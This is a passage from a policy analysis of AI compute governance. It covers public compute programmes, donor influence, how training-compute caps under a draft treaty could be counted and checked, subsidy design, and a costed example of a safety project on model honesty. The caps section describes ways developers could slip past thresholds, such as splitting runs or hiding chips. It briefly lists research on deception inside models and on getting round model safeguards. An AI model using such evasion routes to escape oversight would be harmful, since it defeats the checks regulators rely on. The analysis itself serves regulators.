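It is less clear how much worse university research is as a result. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers on large general-purpose models tended to get more citations when their authors had more compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined leading language-processing conferences and reached the conclusion stated in its title. These findings can both be true, since strong research groups attract chips as well as citations. Neither kind of study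 can measure how many projects researchers never attempted for lack of chips.

Universities may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their frontier models. This is a more serious problem than being unable to build such models, since universities can be useful without doing so.

### Public computers and what they have achieved

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Davies and Vipra put its funding at $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from companies. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with chips, data and models in two and a half years.

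NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting programme. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a single national portal, coordinate suppliers and help users. Most of the compute still has to come from elsewhere, and Congress has not given the programme a permanent legal basis. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes a bipartisan bill that would do so but had repeatedly failed to pass.

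A second NSF programme offers about $100 million for regional hubs, but none of it can buy compute. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each, typically over five years, to pay for technical staff, training and coordination (*State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, 2026). Universities, companies, charities and state governments have to raise the money for chips or cloud services themselves. NSF names Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell among the companies that intend to help. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

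Paying for staff makes sense, because many researchers say they lack skilled people more than chips. But the hubs will be easiest to set up where universities and local industry are already rich. Allen and Taufer compared leading research universities and found that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in the states that NSF targets for extra help in building research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states.

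In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, who heads NSF's computing directorate, says the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful systems. It wants many researchers to have access to systems just below that level, so that they can test new ideas at close enough to full scale that others can take them further.

Britain has concentrated more of its money in one place. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in July 2025 and served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Under one call for proposals, each project can receive between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours. The largest allocation equals 160 chips running for a year, or 40 times the four chips that a typical academic could use in 2024. At the working rate of an H100, it comes to 2×10^24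 FLOP, which would break the draft treaty's ban if a project used it all on one training run.

The European Union pools money from its budget and its member states. Its joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU (2026), reports that it has procured 12 supercomputers, which scientists and companies across Europe can apply to use. It also oversees 19 "AI factories" that, together with 13 smaller partner sites, give start-ups and other small companies free support.

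User numbers are good evidence of demand but little evidence of what the compute achieved. Funders could learn more by comparing the results of groups that narrowly won an allocation with those of groups that narrowly missed one, and by checking whether the groups that missed out found chips elsewhere.

Open schemes can also serve people who already have the most resources. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Smaller universities may have fewer researchers who need such machines, but they also have fewer staff to write applications.

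### Where the money goes and what donors influence

A subsidy paid in cloud credits can tie a research group to one company. The group stores its data on that company's servers and builds its software around the tools there. When the credits run out, the group has to pay the full price or spend time moving everything. *Computational Power and AI*, a report by Vipra and Myers West for the AI Now Institute, describes a similar dependence among start-ups, which often need credits or other deals with large technology companies to enter the market. The report argues that cloud companies have strong incentives to encourage this lock-in.

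The group may still depend on Nvidia after changing cloud provider. Programs for Nvidia's chips use the company's own software, CUDA, which has become standard. Davies and Vipra add that many governments rely on hardware companies to train people to use the chips, which gives those companies another chance to win customers.

Vouchers for commercial clouds reduce the public's risk of buying the wrong hardware, but the money may just subsidise the dominant companies. Some experts Davies and Vipra interviewed said governments could end up paying for large domestic companies to use large foreign companies' chips. A public cluster avoids the cloud company's profit margin, but the government still has to buy chips from a small number of suppliers. If it announces that it wants hardware specifically for AI, it has even fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power.

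Current subsidy schemes are probably too small to change who dominates the chip market. The NAIRR pilot's entire $110 million equals little more than two hours of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest quarterly rate. A scheme may strengthen a company's position more by teaching thousands of researchers to use its products than by buying those products.

Donors can influence research without forbidding anything. API credits steer researchers towards studying a model's answers rather than its training. When a company releases a model openly, many researchers study it, as they did with BERT. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a company can use such releases to draw outside researchers towards topics it cares about. The available chips also influence research. Vipra and Myers West cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits existing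 hardware, whether or not it is the best.

Dependence on donated compute matters most when researchers are supposed to check the donor's products. Companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the NAIRR pilot's funding, so a researcher whose results embarrass one of them may worry about the next allocation. Davies and Vipra recommend that independent boards distribute public compute according to published criteria. This would reduce donors' influence over who gets the compute, but companies could still decide what to donate.

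### Whether sharing would open the market

Supporters of sharing compute argue that it would let more people compete with the large companies. Davies and Vipra found that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small groups of chips, and that even modest access can transform what a small company can do. National Compute, a new venture-backed firm, wants to pool chips from many suppliers and plans to donate $100 million in credits for US government science, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a report by Politico. One of the firm's founders thinks there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

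Shared compute is more likely to increase competition in applications than at the frontier. Even the largest British allocation would provide only 0.2% of the compute needed for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but it could help a start-up adapt an open model, build a specialised one or test a new method.

Publishing better methods could lower the barrier to entry further by reducing the compute that newcomers need. The 70/25 rule would have this effect whenever a published safety experiment also improved capabilities. DeepSeek's open releases have already given other developers a model and some of the methods behind it.

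Each new AI developer may add to the risk of a disaster, so a subsidy that created many new frontier companies would alarm supporters of a cap even if it pleased competition authorities. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest the narrower aim of giving academics compute for work that industry is likely to neglect. Their examples include examining large models, making them more secure, and building models for neglected tropical diseases or languages with little commercial value. Most of that work would improve scrutiny of AI and spread its benefits without creating another frontier company.

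## Designing a cap or a subsidy

Small choices in the wording of a compute cap or subsidy determine whom it affects. For example, a limit on single training runs may not stop a developer who trains the same model in ten smaller steps.

### What a cap counts

| What the rule counts | Example | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| All the training behind one model | The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of "cumulative" training compute | Developers build on other people's models, whose compute may not count |
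| Each training run | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Developers split one large run into several |
| Training compute and cost together | California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | The rule loosens as chips get cheaper |
| A cluster's speed and connections | The 2023 US order, which covered clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Developers spread work over several sites; climate researchers may have to report too |
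| A company's total compute | The 70/25 proposal for compute floors | Companies move chips into subsidiaries or partner firms |

The Californian bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 hours, so it would have fallen below the cost limit once the price dropped below about $1.43 an hour. One-year rentals had already fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. A cost test exempts developers with small budgets, but it is a poor safety limit because cheaper chips don't make a model less dangerous.

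A rule that measures compute in FLOP has to define an operation. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the total number of operations and their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to a different number format.

### Adding linked runs together

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable than one would expect from its official training compute, and recommends that regulators take each into account.

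| Technique | What the developer does | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | No figure; they would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% |
| Extra inference | Uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer | About 100 times |

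A developer who saves 76 per cent uses only 24 per cent of the compute that the model would otherwise need. To correct for this, a regulator would divide the compute used by 0.24. An expanded model that took 3×10^25 FLOP would have counted as 1.25×10^26, above the US order's reporting threshold.

The 15 per cent rule for fine-tuning rests on a finding that performance rises by about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. Any such threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Ten fine-tuning runs of 14 per cent each would add 140 per cent to a model's training compute, so the rule should count the total compute from all of a model's fine-tuning runs. The draft treaty's definitions don't specify whether successive runs count as one.

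Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. The corrections are therefore accurate enough to use in choosing which models to examine more closely, but too rough to use in deciding whether training a model was a crime.

Inference is the hardest of the four to include. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A regulator could test each model with a very large amount of compute per answer before approving its release, instead of counting every customer's use. That would show what a determined user could get the model to do, at least with the methods known at the time.

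### How much margin to leave and who may change it

A limit also needs a margin for more efficient methods nobody has invented yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A cap set at a tenth of the compute that worries the regulator would therefore still leave some margin after one advance of that size.

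Setting a cap ten times lower to leave a margin can block many more models. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in European rules, while no known model exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A cap at the European threshold would have prevented those 20 or so models.

Someone must also be able to move the limit. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. The Californian bill would have had a state agency update the threshold from 2027. Companies will lobby an agency, which is harder to do with a formula, but an agency can respond to new evidence that the drafters of a formula didn't foresee.

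Tests of models just below the limit would be the best evidence for changing it. The draft treaty allows for such tests and requires a review conference every three years. The conferences alone would be far too slow. If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, it falls a thousandfold between conferences.

### Exempting safety work and sparing small users

A cap without a safety exemption would hold back the research that is meant to make lifting the cap possible. The draft treaty lets its technical body permit a supervised run above the 10^24 FLOP ban, or adopt a presumption of approval for a certain kind of run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The head of the technical body decides which activities are safe, but either the United States or China can veto the decision.

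The text mentions "safety evaluations", which are tests of a model, but not safety research in general. It also limits any run above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and the exemption clause doesn't clearly lift that limit. A safety researcher with a new training method is therefore in a worse position than a company using an old one. An exemption for safety work should cover untested methods as well as extra compute, perhaps on condition that the researcher first tries them on a small model.

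If an exemption for safety research is broad, capability researchers will describe their work as safety research to qualify. A panel that includes outside safety researchers could judge individual projects, with a short deadline so that small groups don't run out of money while they wait. Exempting whole companies or laboratories would be quicker, but it would also exempt all their other work.

Small users are easier to exempt. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and very few individuals own more than that. It counts chips as one cluster if they share a building or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet links outside data centres. It also limits a cluster's total memory, to make it harder to train a large model across many small sites.

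### Checking compliance

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of them has an independent technical way to check the figures. It rates 20 possible mechanisms, including the following:

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
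| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer rented and for how long | They omit chips that companies own, and each provider sees only its own customers | Available |
| Customer identity checks | Who controls the customer and its stated purpose | Customers can divide work among providers | Near |
| Chip registry | Where each chip went after manufacture | It doesn't show what the chip is doing | Near |
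| Signal timing | Roughly where a chip is, from how long it takes to answer a server | A skilled evader might relay the signals | Near |
| Inspection | What equipment is in a building | It takes many staff and can't be continuous | Available |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

To check how customers use compute, regulators could start with billing records, which cloud companies already collect. In tests, software has also recognised AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Even if every customer were honest, a system that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary jobs would prompt 500 unnecessary inspections.

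A register of chips would have large gaps at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with access to sales records and permits could find many more. But missing just 1,000 chips would leave enough for more than 60 clusters at the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as limits get lower. Monitoring known data centres is more robust, because inspectors can always cut the power.

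Some ways of enforcing a cap intrude on privacy more than others. A cloud company can add up a customer's chip-hours and warn the regulator when the total nears a threshold, without reading any code or data. Identity checks reveal more, because they show who owns a firm and who its key staff are. Inspections under the draft treaty are the most intrusive, since a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. If a hospital trained a model above 10^22 FLOP, the data could include patient records. The draft requires logs of who looked at the data and forbids inspectors from taking storage devices away, but a foreign inspector could still remember a commercial secret.

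A sensible domestic regime would use billing records for everyone above a modest size, and save inspections for the largest runs and for cases where the records are inconsistent. It would need a separate reporting duty for companies with their own data centres, since these include the most important developers and wouldn't appear in billing records.

### How the rule ends

A domestic cap should state the conditions for lifting it and the rule that will replace it, so that a change of government doesn't lift every restriction at once. A treaty also needs rules for countries that leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement would make leaving much less attractive, but it might also deter some governments from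 joining, and it would be hard to enforce against a nuclear power. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### Money, credits, machine time or access

The designer of a subsidy first has to decide what to give.

| Form | Suits | Likely side effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Groups whose needs differ or change | Each group negotiates alone and may pay high prices | The Alignment Project's grants |
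| Cloud credits | Groups that need chips soon | They depend on one supplier | Amazon's credits for the same project |
| Machine time | Many groups that need similar hardware | Queues and limits on long jobs | The Center for AI Safety's cluster |
| Model access | Research on models that already exist | The model's owner decides what researchers may do | API credits in OpenAI's fellowship |

In *Future of compute review*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit, asked why a government should give researchers compute instead of money. One possible reason is that university purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy. Another is that a national body could negotiate lower prices than a single laboratory. These reasons favour a central contract, with researchers free to take cash instead. Granting time on a public cluster makes sense where demand is steady enough to keep the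 cluster busy.

### Access to existing models

GovAI researchers also proposed that public programmes offer access to large models, not just chips and data. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane wanted the planned US National AI Research Resource to build a platform where researchers could use many models through one API. Researchers could spend their compute allowance there, even on models hosted by companies. The platform would let them fine-tune models, compare their answers and examine some of their inner workings, while its operators watched for misuse.

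The main attraction is cost. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the model use behind one paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 cost about $24:

10,000 prompts × 40 tokens (pieces of words) = 400,000 tokens

400,000 × $0.06 ÷ 1,000 = $24

Rounding up to $100 a study, they calculated that $9.5 million would pay for each of the roughly 19,000 doctoral students in AI in the United States to do five such studies. Training Gopher, a large model from 2021, cost about the same amount. Studies that run AI agents for days cost much more, but still far less than training a large model. Researchers who are given access to a model also don't have to run it themselves. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable machine cost about $200,000.

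Persuading companies to take part is the hardest step. Anderljung and colleagues suggested paying them and protecting their secrets with strong security. A government could also require access to models trained with public compute, though this would cover few of the leading models.

They acknowledged that researchers can do more with a model they can download, but thought better APIs could narrow the gap. For some experiments no API is enough:

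| Experiment | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding ways round a model's safeguards | Questions and answers through an API |
| Correcting a fault with further training | Fine-tuning through an API |
| Looking for signs of deception inside a model | Access to its internal calculations |
| Finding out when a fault first appears in training | Copies saved throughout training, or chips to train a new model |
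| Testing whether different pre-training data makes a model safer | Chips to train at least two models |
| Repeating a study exactly in five years | A downloadable copy, because the company may withdraw the model |

The table suggests that reviewers should first ask whether an existing model could answer the question, then whether a downloadable one could, and pay for pre-training only if neither could.

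### Review that grows with the request

A subsidy for AI research could pay for a dangerous model. To reduce that risk, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in GovAI's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed making review stricter as a project asks for more compute. A small project would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and staff would make spot checks. A large project would follow the US government's framework for managing AI risks, undergo a longer review and agree in advance how to publish and use the model. The programme could also require an outside audit, or let a few dozen researchers try the model first and reward them for finding flaws.

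This puts most of the effort into the few projects that could produce very capable models, and spares a student running a small experiment. But some small models are dangerous. GovAI's own evidence to the British review describes scientists who reversed a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. The system proposed several that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Heim and Anderljung accept that sensitive fields may need stricter rules regardless of how much compute a project uses. A short list of topics that always trigger a full review, such as the design of toxins or viruses, would cover the clearest cases.

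One proposal was to set the tiers as fractions of the compute used to train the leading models, with lower thresholds for fields such as protein folding, where models are smaller. That may have worked in 2022, but frontier training runs have since grown too large. If the top tier began at 1 per cent of a 10^27 FLOP run, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, five times the largest allocation on Britain's Isambard-AI, and no academic project would reach it. Fixed thresholds, perhaps at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would distinguish better between small and large academic projects, and the programme could revise them each year.

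### Choosing projects and judging results

Funders can save effort by accepting only people another funder has already chosen, as the Center for AI Safety did with holders of Schmidt Sciences grants. But this excludes newcomers and repeats any mistakes the first funder made. Open applications are fairer if the forms are short and the programme helps people who have never used a large cluster. Reviewers should judge how much a project would teach people about safety, how far it would advance capabilities, and whether it needs the compute requested.

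Recipients of public support should normally have to publish their results, including failed experiments, so that others don't pay to repeat them. Trained models need more care, and GovAI suggested that the programme could host them behind its own API, so that other researchers could study them without being able to copy them.

A programme can give each group money to hire an engineer, or it can employ a shared team. Small groups rarely have enough work for a full-time engineer, so a shared team usually makes better use of scarce engineers. But the team may favour routine requests over unusual ones, and a large project will still need its own engineer.

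The programme should decide how to measure success before it makes the first award, because it will need records of the applicants it rejected as well as those it funded. Useful measures include whether other researchers could repeat a result, whether it held on larger models, and whether any developer changed its practice because of it. These are more useful than counting papers, which would reward groups for splitting their work into small pieces.

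### One project under both schemes

Suppose a safety group wants 10^23 FLOP to find out whether removing stories about deceit from the pre-training data makes a model more honest. It works under a regime like the draft treaty, which monitors runs above 10^22 FLOP. At the working rate used earlier:

10^23 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^8 seconds ≈ 70,000 chip-hours

70,000 × $2.74 ≈ $190,000

Renting the chips would cost $315,000 at Nebius's list price of $4.50 per chip-hour. The work would take six months on 16 H100s or about six and a half weeks on 64. The group also needs an engineer. A thousand hours of their time would add $150,000 at $150 an hour, the rate the Anthropic study paid its human researchers.

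The group could train two models with 4×10^22 FLOP each and keep 2×10^22 for later tests. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so each model could have 7 billion parameters and learn from about 950 billion tokens. The group could instead train twenty smaller models with 4×10^21 FLOP each.

| | Two larger models | Twenty smaller models |
|---|---|---|
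| Approval if the regulator counts each run separately | Needed for both | Not needed |
| Approval if the regulator adds linked runs together | Needed | Needed, because they total 8×10^22 FLOP |
| Scientific strength | Closer to models that people use | Shows whether the result is just chance |

The counting rule could therefore affect how the group designs its research. If the regulator counts runs separately, the group has a reason to choose twenty small models even when two larger ones would answer its question better. If the regulator adds them together, it has to supervise twenty models that are each too small to need approval. Counting runs separately makes more sense for separate models trained from scratch, since twenty small models aren't equivalent to one large one. The regulator should add runs together when they train the same model or when one model helps to train the next.

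The two larger models would go through the treaty's full approval process, with a report in advance and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The treaty's technical body could also ask for copies of each model during training. If the group used 64 chips, these would have to be in a declared facility, which a large cloud company would presumably already have.

Both runs are well below the 10^24 ban, so the group doesn't need an exemption from it. The group does need the presumption of approval, and would have to persuade the technical body that pre-training two models is a safety activity. It would also need permission for its data filter, because data selection is one of the methods the draft regulates. An exemption based only on size would leave the group waiting for the technical body to add the filter to its list of approved methods.

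The subsidy's review would be lighter. The request is for about 5 per cent of the largest allocation on Isambard-AI. Under the fixed tiers suggested above, each of the two runs would be in the middle tier, so the funder would want a signed code of conduct and a plan for storing and sharing the models. The funder should also ask whether the group could use an existing model instead. This group couldn't, because it is changing the pre-training data. If it only wanted to make a finished model more honest, it could fine-tune an open one without the regulator's approval, perhaps for a few thousand dollars.

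Before committing $190,000, the funder could pay for a pilot of 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $1,900 in chips and fall below the monitoring threshold. If the filter made no difference to several small models, the group could revise its plan before involving any inspectors.

The regulator and the funder could accept the same project description, so that a small group writes it only once, but they should decide separately. If a grant automatically brought an exemption from the cap, companies would apply for small grants just to get the exemption. The funder should also start the group's credits on the day the regulator approves the runs, because credits that start earlier may expire before the inspectors finish reading the code.
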